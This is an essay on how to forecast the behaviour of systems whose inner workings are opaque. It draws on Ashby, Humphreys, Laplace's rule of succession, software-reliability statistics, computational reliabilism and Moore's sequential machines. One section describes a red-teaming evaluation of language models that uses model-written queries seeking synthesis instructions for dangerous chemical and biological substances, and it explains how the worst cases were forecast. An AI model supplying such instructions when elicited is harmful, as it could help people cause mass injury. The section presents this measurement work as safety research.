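# Forecasting and precaution when a system's inner workings are unknown

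## What it means not to know how a system works

People often have to forecast the behaviour of systems whose inner workings they do not understand. Psychiatrists prescribe drugs whose effects nobody can fully explain, governments manage economies that no model fully describes, banks depend on software whose authors retired long ago, and companies release AI models whose abilities they learn by testing them. Forecasting such systems raises problems in epistemology (the study of knowledge and justified belief), statistics, decision theory (the study of rational choice) and reliability engineering (the study of how and how often things fail). The phrase "we don't know how it works" covers quite different situations in these fields, and a forecast that is reasonable in one situation can be reckless in another.

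### The sealed box

People usually picture a system with unknown workings as a black box, which they know only by its inputs and outputs. The classic treatment is *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, an early figure in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things). Ashby traced the problem to electrical engineering, where an engineer is given a sealed device with terminals, may apply any voltage to it, and has to work out what he can about the contents from the output. Sometimes the device really was sealed, as when a secret bomb-sight became defective and someone had to decide without opening it whether to send it back for repair or scrap it. A child who learns to work a door handle without seeing the latch faces the same problem, as does a doctor who tests the speech of a patient with brain damage.

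Whoever studies such a box ends up with a dated list of inputs and outputs, and Ashby drew a strict conclusion from that: everything one can learn from the box is a re-coding of the list. His worked example has two input states and four output states, which makes eight combinations. From seventeen successive readings the experimenter can fill in a table that gives the next output for each combination. The readings never conflict, so the box behaves like a deterministic machine. But only seven of the eight entries get filled. The output state that the last entry concerns turned up once, at the start, and no setting of the inputs brings it back. (Ashby's more dramatic example of a state to which nobody can return was an enemy mine that explodes under examination.)

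Even a complete table of a system's inputs and outputs would not determine its inner workings. Ashby cited Claude Shannon's result that indefinitely many different relay networks can produce any given behaviour. This hardly matters to a forecaster when a system has few possible inputs, because the complete table predicts the next output whatever the wiring. It matters a great deal when a system has more possible inputs than anyone could try, because two systems with different machinery can agree on every test so far and still give different results on the next one.

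### Opacity depends on who asks

Few of the systems that forecasters struggle with are sealed in Ashby's sense. Chemists, for example, can know a drug's exact atomic structure and still not know how the drug works. Philosophers use a broader term, opacity, whose standard definition comes from work on computer simulation. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if X does not know all of the process's "epistemically relevant elements" at t. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know them all.

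This definition depends mostly on the word "relevant", which Humphreys left fairly open. He wrote that what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) made it depend on the person and the person's purpose too. His example is a program that has learned from past customers to rate the risk of a loan. The teller who types in an application needs to know what to enter and in which format. The colleague who decides on the loan needs to know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. A regulator wants to know why the program gives the ratings it does, and in particular whether it has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with default. The engineer who has to correct such a fault needs to know how the program gets from input to output. Opacity is therefore a person's lack of the knowledge about a system's workings that matters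 to their question, and the same program can be transparent to the teller but opaque to the regulator.

A person can lack knowledge of how a system works because someone else is withholding it. A bank may tell a customer only that "the system" declined her credit card, even though its own analysts could find out why. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls this shallow opacity, and disclosure is enough to end it.

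Opacity that comes from complexity is harder to deal with. The programmers of a large simulation may hide nothing, but, as Humphreys points out, its computations are too fast and complex for any person or team to retrace in practice. A drug's effects in the human body are similarly hard to trace because a great many parts interact at once. Research can reduce this kind of opacity piece by piece, but nobody can guarantee how quickly.

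Some processes may be beyond what people could ever understand, however long they worked at it. Humphreys calls this essential opacity, and it is close to what Müller calls deep opacity, where even experts cannot possibly know what a system might do. The line between the very complex and the incomprehensible is less clear than these definitions suggest. Zednik takes the impossibility to be practical, a result of limited time, money and computing power, so better tools of analysis can move the line. Humphreys himself allowed that a new class of mathematical functions might one day replace some simulations with exact solutions, which would remove their opacity. The fact that nobody understands a system today is therefore only weak evidence that nobody ever could, and the stronger claim needs its own argument.

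### Opacity and unpredictability

Not knowing how a system works and not being able to predict it can each occur without the other. They are easy to confuse because they often occur together.

A clockmaker who understands a mechanical clock can predict roughly where its hands will be next Tuesday. She can also say what will eventually stop it, because she knows about springs and worn gear teeth. A double pendulum, in which one rod swings from the end of another, is just as well understood, and physicists can write down its full equations of motion. But two releases that differ by less than anyone can measure soon follow entirely different paths, so nobody can predict where the lower rod will point long after the start. Physicists can still use the equations to predict that, without an outside push, the pendulum will never swing higher than its initial energy allows, however long it runs.

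Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than half a century, and researchers still disagree about how it steadies mood. Doctors can nonetheless predict fairly well what the usual dose does across the usual range of patients. They can also predict the harm that too much of it causes, which is why they check its level in the blood. A long record of reliable results justifies their confidence.

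A company might deploy a newly trained AI model in a setting where nobody has tried it, so there is no record of how it behaves there. Nobody can explain in enough detail how the model arrives at its outputs, and a record from another setting may or may not apply. This makes the model hard to predict, but it doesn't follow that anything could happen. Ashby remarked that when a box's behaviour can't be predicted from one step to the next, its averages over a long record may still be predictable.

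The lithium and the model are both opaque, but they differ mostly in their track records, meaning their observed behaviour in testing or use. Doctors who use lithium in the ordinary way stay inside the range that its record covers, so opacity makes forecasting only a little harder. It matters much more for a patient unlike any treated before, or for a combination of drugs that no one has tried, because only knowledge of the mechanism (the parts of the system and how they interact to produce its behaviour) could then replace the record as a basis for forecasts.

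### The dispute over neural networks

People disagree about whether trained AI models are opaque at all. Most current models are artificial neural networks, which consist of many simple arithmetic units connected by links. Adjustable numbers called weights set the strength of the links. Developers choose the layout and the training data, and an automatic procedure then changes the weights little by little until the outputs fit the examples well. The talk in AI3SD's *Interpreting opacity* starts from the puzzle that leading designers still call their systems opaque, even though people know everything that goes on inside these networks and designers also know the data and the training method.

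Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) argue in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, a May preprint, that the designers are wrong to call networks black boxes. In their view, people know a network's structure because they built it, and they also know its functional role (what it is for) and the mathematical function they want it to approximate. They think the black-box label misapplies mysterianism, the idea that nobody can understand the human mind, to a piece of engineering. They also suspect a commercial motive, since mystification helps to sell the product. They answer the objection that networks surprise their makers by saying that every computational system does, from pendulums to databases, and that experts still understand its computational properties.

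If a black box is a system that people know only by its inputs and outputs, then a neural network is not a black box to developers who can inspect its weights, though it is to a customer who can reach it only through a company's website. A system can also be unpredictable even when people understand it perfectly well, as with the double pendulum. The difficulty of reading a few billion weights does not support any metaphysical conclusion.

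The argument leaves out the procedure that training produced. Suppose two networks have learned to add two-digit numbers, one by in effect storing a table of sums and the other by carrying digits from column to column. They have the same layout, purpose and target function, and both are always right on two-digit numbers, but the first fails on three-digit numbers. An inspector who knew everything that Guest and colleagues list could not tell which network she had. The weights would differ, but she would still have to work out what they do. Zednik had made the related observation years earlier that developers, who normally have access to the weights, are often the first to ask for further explanation, because the features of the world that a network has come to represent need not correspond to individual weights.

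The target function is the one the developers *want*, and the network may learn a different one. In a much-repeated story, which Zednik retells and calls probably apocryphal, a network was trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the friendly tanks in its training photographs stood in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network sorted the pictures correctly by the weather. The story shows how somebody could know the network's structure, purpose and target function and still be badly wrong about how it will classify a friendly tank under cloud.

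Anyone who has a network's weights can run a copy to see exactly how it responds to a particular input, at least where the program adds no random element. A doctor cannot do this with a patient. A defender of Guest and colleagues could argue that the weights therefore tell us everything we need, but a forecast of long-run behaviour concerns inputs that nobody has yet written down. Running the copy on more examples lengthens Ashby's list quickly and easily, but the list still covers only inputs that have been tried. A forecaster would like a fact about the mechanism that also covers untried cases, as the energy limit does for the pendulum. She can derive from an image classifier's equations that it will always return one of its labels, but not that the label will be right.

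The two sides are largely answering different questions. Someone who asks what sort of object a neural network is, or whether it needs a new kind of science, can get far with the knowledge that Guest and colleagues describe. A forecaster needs to know which features of the input the output depends on, and whether that dependence will hold where the system will be used. She doesn't need a complete account of the weights, just as the clockmaker doesn't need atomic physics. The tank story suggests that she also needs to know about things outside the system, such as how the photographs were taken.

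### Priors, trials and changed conditions

Putting numbers on any of this takes a little vocabulary from probability theory, and one invented example is enough to introduce it. An engineer has a box that always gives the same output for the same input. The box is either sound, in which case it never fails, or defective, in which case it fails on one input in ten. Before testing it she gives each possibility a probability of one half, say because half of the earlier boxes from this factory were defective. These starting probabilities are her *prior*. (Ashby made room for such knowledge when he noted that experimenters have often had experience with boxes of the same class.)

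She then tries twenty inputs, picked at random, and sees no failure. A sound box was certain to pass. A defective one had a probability of $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12, of passing by luck. *Updating* on the evidence means multiplying the prior probability of each possibility by the probability it gave to what she saw, and then rescaling so that the results add up to one:

$$P(\text{defective} \mid \text{20 passes}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.12}{0.5 \times 0.12 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.11$$

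A colleague who started with a prior of 0.9 that the box was defective would end at about 0.52 after the same tests. Both people's arithmetic is correct, but they started too far apart for twenty trials to bring them into agreement.

The figure of 0.12 also depends on the trials being *independent and alike*, meaning that the result of one does not alter the chances in the next and each has the same chance of exposing the defect. If the engineer had pressed the same button twenty times, the box would have repeated itself, she would really have made a single trial, and the probability of a defect would have fallen only from 0.50 to 0.47. In practice, it is seldom so easy to see that the trials fail this condition. Ashby observed that nobody can conduct the same experiment twice, and that the best one can do is another experiment which differs in some way "that is agreed to be negligible".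 To agree on that, people need some idea of what makes a difference inside the box, so even counting trials requires a little knowledge of the mechanism.

Finally, suppose that the defect causes failures only in frost, and that she did all her testing in July. A defective box would have been just as likely to pass as a sound one, so her twenty trials, or even twenty thousand, would not change the probability of a defect. This is a *change of conditions*, a difference between the circumstances in which people observed a system and those in which they will use it. In machine learning, it is usually called distribution shift.

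Using a system can itself change the conditions that made its predictions accurate. In a case from Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable*, a team wanted to identify pneumonia patients at low risk of complications, so that hospitals could treat them as outpatients. The neural networks the team tried were right more often than any other method. Another method produced rules that people could read, and one of those rules was to send home patients who also had asthma, a group that doctors know to be in particular danger. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had been giving these patients intensive care and they had done well on it. If doctors had followed the rule, they would have withdrawn the care that produced the pattern. They caught the problem because they could read the rule and knew that asthma put these patients in danger.

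Anyone who has to rely on a system they cannot explain faces three questions. What can they predict from its track record, partial knowledge of its mechanism, and a prior that others may not share? Is their ignorance itself a reason for concern, or does it only leave them without reassurance? And what should they do while they still cannot explain the system?

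## What a record of good behaviour supports

Russell (1912), in *The Problems of Philosophy*, described a chicken whose owner fed it every day of its life and then one day wrung its neck. The chicken didn't know why the man fed it and had only the record of past feedings to go on. Judging by that record alone, its grounds for expecting to be fed were strongest on the day it died.

Some records are strong evidence of what will happen next. John Stuart Mill asked in 1843 why a single instance is sometimes enough to establish a general rule, while in other cases a vast number of instances without a known exception do little to establish one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* pairs his question with two claims about the passengers on a bus. If one passenger is moving north, so are all the others. But if the first twenty passengers were all born on prime-numbered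 days of the month, we would still have no particular reason to expect the same of the twenty-first. We know that the bus moves all its passengers together, but we know of nothing that would make their birthdays follow a pattern.

A forecaster who knows nothing about how a system works has only a count of the times it has behaved well or badly. She can calculate how strongly that count supports a forecast, at least if the trials are independent and alike.

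### Two rules for a clean record

The oldest answer comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose that a system succeeds on each trial with the same unknown probability $p$, and that the forecaster starts by treating every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. For any given $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $p^n$. Averaging over all the values of $p$ gives the overall chance of $n$ successes:

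$$\int_0^1 p^n \, dp = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

In the same way, the overall chance of $n+1$ successes in a row is $1/(n+2)$. To find the probability of one more success after $n$ of them, she divides:

$$P(\text{next trial succeeds} \mid n \text{ successes}) = \frac{1/(n+2)}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success after n successes and no failures as (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, it gives 11/12. For a chicken that has been fed on each of 1,000 mornings, it gives a 1 in 1,002 chance of not being fed tomorrow.

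The rule covers only the next trial, but a forecast of long-run behaviour has to cover many. The same division gives a probability of $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$ for $m$ further successes in a row. After 1,000 good mornings, the chance that the next one is good is 1,001/1,002, but the chance that the next 1,000 are all good is 1,001/2,001, or about a half.

Another rule needs no prior at all. If a system fails on each trial with probability $q$, it gets through $n$ trials cleanly with probability $(1-q)^n$. The forecaster asks how large $q$ could be before a clean record would have been a real surprise, say one with a probability below 5%. Setting $(1-q)^n = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives

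$$q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To claim with 95% confidence that a safety function fails less than once in 10,000 demands, an engineer needs 30,000 demands without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three, after the factor of 3 between the two numbers, which rises to 4.6 for 99% confidence. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates these numbers for engineers who have to meet an international safety standard.

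After 3,000 clean trials, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is still just about compatible with the record. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 1,000 failures. The record gives no reason to expect those failures, since the true rate may be zero, but it doesn't rule them out.

The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. Engineers often read it as a 95% probability that the system is as good as claimed, and Ladkin and Littlewood describe it that way too, but that probability requires a prior. Under Laplace's uniform prior the two readings agree almost exactly, because the probability of a failure rate above $q$ after $n$ clean trials is $(1-q)^{n+1}$. Someone with good reason to distrust the system beforehand would get a much lower probability from the same trials.

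### How long a system will keep running

Many systems run continuously, so it makes more sense to count hours than trials. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean test of such a system says about its future. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate of $\lambda$ per hour, so that the chance of surviving $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. To represent an observer who knows nothing in advance, they treated every value of $\lambda$ as equally likely. After $t_0$ clean hours, this observer's beliefs about the rate have the density $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$, and her chance of seeing a further $t$ clean hours is

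$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t} \, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0} \, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 clean hours, the system has a 1 in 2 chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours, a 1 in 10 chance of surviving the next 9,000, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving the next million. This is Laplace's result again, applied to hours instead of trials. An observer who has only the record can give even odds that a clean stretch will last as long again, so even odds on another billion clean hours would require a record of a billion clean hours, or about 114,000 years.

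Littlewood and Strigini admitted that this prior is rather unrealistic. They also found that a more usual way of representing ignorance breaks down when a test shows no failures, because it gives no usable forecast at all. But they thought that no quibble about the details could close a gap of several orders of magnitude. For observers who do know something in advance, they gave a general formula:

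$$P(\text{survives a further } t \mid t_0 \text{ clean hours}) = \left( \frac{b + t_0}{b + t_0 + t} \right)^a$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ describe the prior. The observer reasons roughly as if she had already watched the system for $b$ hours and seen $a$ failures, where $a$ need not be a whole number. The formula for the ignorant observer is the case with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$.

Suppose a regulator wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but has time to test it for only 1,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini worked out what she would have to believe beforehand for a failure-free test to give her those odds. One such prior has $a = 0.11$ and $b = 837.2$, which gives the system a 0.458 chance of surviving a million hours before any testing. Another has $a = 0.5$ and $b = 332{,}333$, which gives it a 0.499 chance. In both cases the test raises the chance only slightly,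 to 0.5.

Passing a 1,000-hour test adds little evidence that a system is very reliable, because less reliable systems usually pass too. A system that fails every 100,000 hours on average has a 99.0% chance of surviving 1,000 hours, and one that fails every million hours has a 99.9% chance. A clean result therefore favours the better system by a factor of only about 1.01. Any stronger preference for the better system has to come from what the regulator believed before the test.

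She might get such a belief from the developer's history. But if ten out of ten earlier products met the standard, Laplace's rule gives only 11/12 for the next one, and then only if the new product really belongs with the old ones. The choice of comparison can matter more than the arithmetic. Russell's chicken would have reached a very different forecast if it had counted the fates of grown chickens on the farm instead of its own breakfasts. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. (They asked whether building a system that lands an aircraft is like building one that flies it.)

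Bridge builders can also gain confidence by designing for much heavier loads than a bridge will ever carry. This works when failures come from too much of some identifiable stress. Software failures mostly come from particular combinations of events that nobody thought of, which are hard to guard against with a safety margin.

### Failures too rare to test for

Some requirements are so strict that no practical test could check whether a system meets them. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this requirement would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over thirty years.

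In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long a test would have to run. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour mission, which means a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. A tester running a single copy would wait over a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the wait would fall to a million hours, or about 114 years. A useful test would take longer, because one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. If the test produced no failures, the tester would need 30 billion hours to reach 95% confidence under the rule of three, or about 342 years with the same 10,000 copies.

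Faster testing can sometimes help a great deal. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a system that receives one input a month would need only about 16 days of testing if a tester could try a new input every tenth of a second. The time needed depends on how many inputs make up a mission and how quickly someone can simulate them. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs per second in normal use, so simulating its inputs takes roughly as long as flying it.

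A developer can also improve the program by repairing each fault that testing reveals. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th. Over the same period, total running time rose from 6,380 to 74,364, so the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold while the running time grew nearly twelvefold. Testing tends to expose the faults that cause frequent failures first, and those that remain can cause failures extremely rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

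Butler and Finelli extrapolated this kind of improvement for six experimental programs. In one, the first six repairs cut the failure probability per input from 0.98 to below 0.001. If the trend continued, the program would meet their target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults alone would take about 340,000 years of running. For the other five programs, the equivalent time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

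None of this shows that aircraft software is unreliable. Very reliable systems exist, and Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were by using many of them for years. When that would take too long, designers can try to rely less on the software. Under British nuclear guidance at the time, designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, which pushed them towards separate backup mechanisms.

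### When the trials are not independent

All the calculations so far assume that the trials are independent and alike. The engineer who tested only in July showed how badly this assumption can mislead, but she had made a mistake. Most testers are in a more awkward position because they think their trials are probably independent but can't be sure.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, built this doubt into the calculation. They used a model in which a system fails on a fraction $q$ of trials overall, and in which a failure has a probability $r$ of leading straight to another failure. If $r$ equals $q$ the trials are independent, and if $r$ is larger the failures come in clusters. To keep the overall rate at $q$, a failure must then follow a success with probability $(1-r)q/(1-q)$. The chance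 of $n$ clean trials is therefore

$$(1-q)\left(1 - \frac{(1-r)\,q}{1-q}\right)^{n-1}$$

The earlier example of 3,000 clean trials shows how much this matters. For a system that fails once in 1,000 uses, the formula gives:

| Probability that a failure follows a failure | Chance of 3,000 clean trials |
| --- | --- |
| 0.001 (independent trials) | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.999 |

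The system's average failure rate is the same in every row. But when failures bunch together, there are fewer bunches, so a test is more likely to fall between them. With $r = 0.5$, the 3,000 trials provide about as much evidence as 1,500 independent ones. With $r = 1$, every later trial has the same result as the first, so the other 2,999 add no information. In the same way, a system with a failure rate worse than 1 in 10,000 could pass a test of any length with probability as high as 0.9999.

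Salako and Zhao then considered three imaginary assessors who want to show that a nuclear plant's protection system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Each assigns a 5% probability to successive results being positively correlated, and the calculation assumes the worst case consistent with that doubt. As tests without failure accumulate, the confidence of someone who assumes the results are independent approaches certainty, while the three assessors' confidence rises to a peak and then falls towards zero.

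A long run of tests without a failure can eventually make people less confident in a system. A fairly good system, say one that fails once in 100,000 demands, should still show a failure sooner or later. If it goes through millions of independent tests without one, the record starts to look suspicious. Perhaps the test cases were all easy, or whoever checked the outputs was missing the failures. (This is why Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect detection of failures before anyone applies the standard formulas.) A bad system would pass such a test as easily as a good one, and as the clean record grows, a flawed test becomes a more likely explanation for it.

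This conclusion depends on the assessors' starting beliefs, which gave no probability to the system being completely free of faults. A faultless system would explain an endless clean record at least as well as a broken test would. Salako and Zhao report that, in preliminary work that allows for a faultless system, the cautious and ordinary calculations agree much better. So the fall towards zero doesn't apply to long records in general. Even so, beyond some point, checking whether the tests could have caught a failure is more useful than running more of them.

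### When the prior is weak

An assessor may also have too little evidence to choose a full prior. She might be able to defend a statement such as "I am 90% sure that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands" but not a claim about how that 90% is distributed across lower failure rates. She can then use conservative Bayesian inference, which means considering every prior that fits the statements she can defend, updating each on the test results, and reporting the most pessimistic result.

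In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate how much more evidence this caution requires. In one example, the assessor wants a 99% probability that the software will handle the next 46 demands. With Laplace's uniform prior, she needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure, since 4,603/4,649 is 0.990. If she instead commits only to the probability that the uniform prior gives to each of three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between that and one in 10,000, and anything worse, she needs 46,861, about ten times as many.

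The extra demands guard against the worst prior that fits the three statements, which puts nearly all the probability on a single failure rate, about 1 in 4,200 in this example. A system with that rate has some chance of passing the test and then failing in the next 46 demands. A much worse system would almost certainly have failed the test, and a much better one would pose little danger in those 46 demands. Salako and Muhammad use this prior to show which unfavourable claims the assessor's evidence can't yet refute, and don't suggest that she believes it.

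A single failure raises the number of demands the assessor needs by much more, to a total of 9,229 with the uniform prior and 52,320 with the worst-case prior. If her defensible statements are vaguer than in this example, she may never get back to 99%, however many clean demands follow. This is because the worst prior may place all the probability for the best range on perfect software, and one failure rules that out, leaving only the probability in the worse ranges.

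Worst-case reasoning of this kind shows how much of a favourable forecast came from the tests and how much from details of the prior that nobody had a reason for. Here those details made a tenfold difference. The method would be a poor guide to what will probably happen, and it still requires judgement, because the assessor has to defend her partial statements and the worst prior for one claim is often not the worst for another.

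### Counting near misses

A tester who can measure how close each trial came to failure learns much more than one who records only success or failure over the same number of trials. Engineers deciding how high to build a river wall, for example, measure the highest water level in each year as well as counting the years in which the town flooded. They use those levels to estimate how high the worst flood in a century might be.

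*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to language models, the AI systems that answer questions in text. A developer may test a model on a few hundred or a few thousand queries before releasing it to users who send billions. Because models usually pick their words partly at random, the same query can get a harmless answer many times and a dangerous one occasionally. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, therefore measured each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that it produces a given unwanted behaviour. A tester can estimate this by sending the query many times, or with less computation if she has access to the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs.

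Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. To forecast those, Jones and colleagues gave each query a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, where $p$ is its elicitation probability. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other rare extremes, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

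$$\log(\text{fraction of queries that score above } \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fitted this straight line to the ten highest scores in a test set and extended it. To forecast the worst of 100,000 queries, for example, they found the score the line gives for a fraction of 1 in 100,000.

The exponent of the worst query's elicitation probability shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that in a small test the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If the pattern holds, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about $10^{-2.7}$, or 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about $10^{-1.8}$, or 1 in 60. The tester may not have seen any dangerous answers in her 1,000 queries, but she can predict that some later user will find a query that produces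 one fairly often.

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all seeking instructions for making it. They then forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be, using samples of 100 to 1,000. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% over all the settings. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. Theirs were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores, including those of ordinary queries.

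A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some of the misses were much larger. The average error over all the settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Errors of that size are easier to accept when the alternative is the rule of three, which can't rule out failure rates below about 1 in 300 after a clean test of 900. But the line is fitted to only the ten highest scores, so another sample of queries could give a noticeably different one. The experiments also used models from 2024 and covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. Extending the forecasts to billions of queries assumes that the line stays straight beyond the range tested.

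The method also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues stated this assumption but did not study what happens when it fails. They mention that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, and that people may put a more capable model to new uses. Either can make the forecast wrong even if the model stays the same. The method is probably better at predicting what many more users of the same kind will find than what a determined newcomer will find.

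### Trust without insight

Several philosophers argue that a good enough record, together with other outside evidence, can justify trust in a system that nobody understands. The most familiar support for this view comes from medicine, where a trial that compares treated with untreated patients can show that a drug helps even if nobody can explain why. Doctors prescribe lithium, for example, although researchers still haven't agreed on how it works, and waiting for them to agree would have denied patients the drug.

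The philosopher Juan Durán has developed this idea into a theory of algorithms that he calls computational reliabilism. His *Beyond transparency* (2025) defends a version in which a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives true outputs most of the time. People can judge this without tracing how the algorithm got from input to output. They look at its technical performance, the methods and expertise used to build and maintain it, and whether a competent scientific community accepts its results. Durán compares such an algorithm to a microscope, which biologists trust partly because its makers used the laws of optics to construct and calibrate it.

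Computational reliabilism requires more than a good record. Durán writes that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record" and treats it as a propensity, meaning what the algorithm would do over an appropriate range of cases. His main example is a neural network from 2016 that classified people as criminals or non-criminals from identity photographs, with a reported accuracy of about 95%. As one of several checks, the two computer scientists who built it retrained it on random labels. Its accuracy dropped to 48%, so it had evidently picked up a real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that nobody was justified in believing on this basis that a given person was a criminal, because facial traits alone are no grounds for such a belief.

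He seems right about the photographs, but the example shows how much computational reliabilism depends on knowledge beyond the record. We reject the network because of what we know about faces and crime, and we trust the microscope because of what we know about light. In Littlewood and Strigini's terms, this outside evidence supplies the prior. Their arithmetic limits the approach, because nearly all the confidence in a very strong claim has to come from the outside evidence, and somebody has to show that this evidence is strong enough to justify it.

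The definition itself doesn't account for how much harm a rare failure does. An algorithm that gives true outputs 999 times in 1,000 is right most of the time, which would be excellent for sorting holiday photographs but terrible for flying an aircraft. A defender could sensibly answer that people should demand more reliability when more is at stake, but nobody can test for the more demanding levels. Medicine has the same problem. If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial suffers a certain side effect, then by the rule of three the drug could still cause it in 1 patient in 1,000, which is why regulators keep collecting reports after a drug goes on sale.

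Forecasting is harder still when conditions change. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss a customer who wants to use an operating system in a safety-critical product and has logs of 100 million hours without a relevant failure, far more than the standard formulas require. But the formulas apply only if the future inputs have exactly the same distribution as the past ones, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that a similar distribution is not enough. Some software has a hidden maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on and which stops the software doing its normal job. Logs from ordinary use would not show this mode. If the new product occasionally sends that combination, the software will fail when it does, even though every other input is the same as before.

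Taken literally, this requirement would rule out almost every forecast, since no future is exactly like the past. People therefore have to judge which differences are harmless, and they can be wrong even about a system they built. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's cases, developers had tried to avoid any dependence on satellite navigation signals and assured the assessors that their software had none. When the assessors jammed the signals, the software soon stopped working properly.

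In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) defend opaque methods while taking this difficulty into account. They consider whether astronomers should use machine learning to help turn radio signals into pictures of black holes. The signals are so sparse that very different pictures fit them, and astronomers cannot check the pictures against a close-up view. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can still establish that an opaque method is reliable under a specified range of conditions, but should trust it only where other methods provide independent checks on its results. Where such checks exist, they see little need to explain how the method works. They are more worried about the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, because the simulations used to interpret it are poorly understood, which limits what machine learning could safely contribute.

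Independent checks help because they don't assume that the future will resemble the past. If two methods with different weaknesses suddenly give different results, something has probably changed, even if nobody yet knows what. But this works only if the methods fail in different circumstances. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, in the hope that one program would be right when another was wrong. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than if they had failed independently, because different programs tend to go wrong on the same hard inputs.

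## What knowledge of the mechanism adds to a forecast

In 1956, Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, proved that no finite experiment can fully identify a machine about which the tester knows nothing in advance. His *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* deals with finite-state machines, which have a limited number of internal states. The present state and the input determine the machine's next state, and the tester sees an output that depends on the state. Moore showed that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would give the same results, though a further experiment could tell the two apart.

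If the experiment consists of 1,000 inputs, for example, an engineer could build a second machine that contains a copy of the first and a counter. The second machine matches the first for 1,000 steps and then gives different outputs. Moore's two machines are a problem for a forecaster because they differ only after the experiment has stopped, which is the period the forecaster wants to know about. Ashby's relay networks didn't pose this problem, since they behaved the same despite their different wiring.

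The second machine needs memory for its counter. Knowing a single fact about the inside of a device, such as a limit on its number of states, can make an otherwise impossible task possible. If the tester knows that a device has at most 50 states and she keeps pressing the same button, the device must return to an earlier state within 50 presses, and from then on it repeats the same cycle. After 100 presses she has seen enough to predict its response to every later press of that button. Moore proved that a known limit on the number of states also makes it possible to identify the whole machine, and so predict its response to every sequence of inputs, provided that it can get from any state to any other.

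The task can still take a very long time. Moore's example was a combination lock with seven states and ten possible inputs, the digits 0 to 9. Each correct digit moves the lock forward by one state and a wrong digit sends it back, so it opens after six correct digits in a row. There are a million possible combinations, and a tester may have to try them all. Because a string of $L$ digits contains only $L - 5$ runs of six, this requires at least 1,000,005 digits, which takes eleven and a half days at one digit a second. A twelve-digit lock needs only six more states, but trying all its combinations at the same rate would take about 32,000 years.

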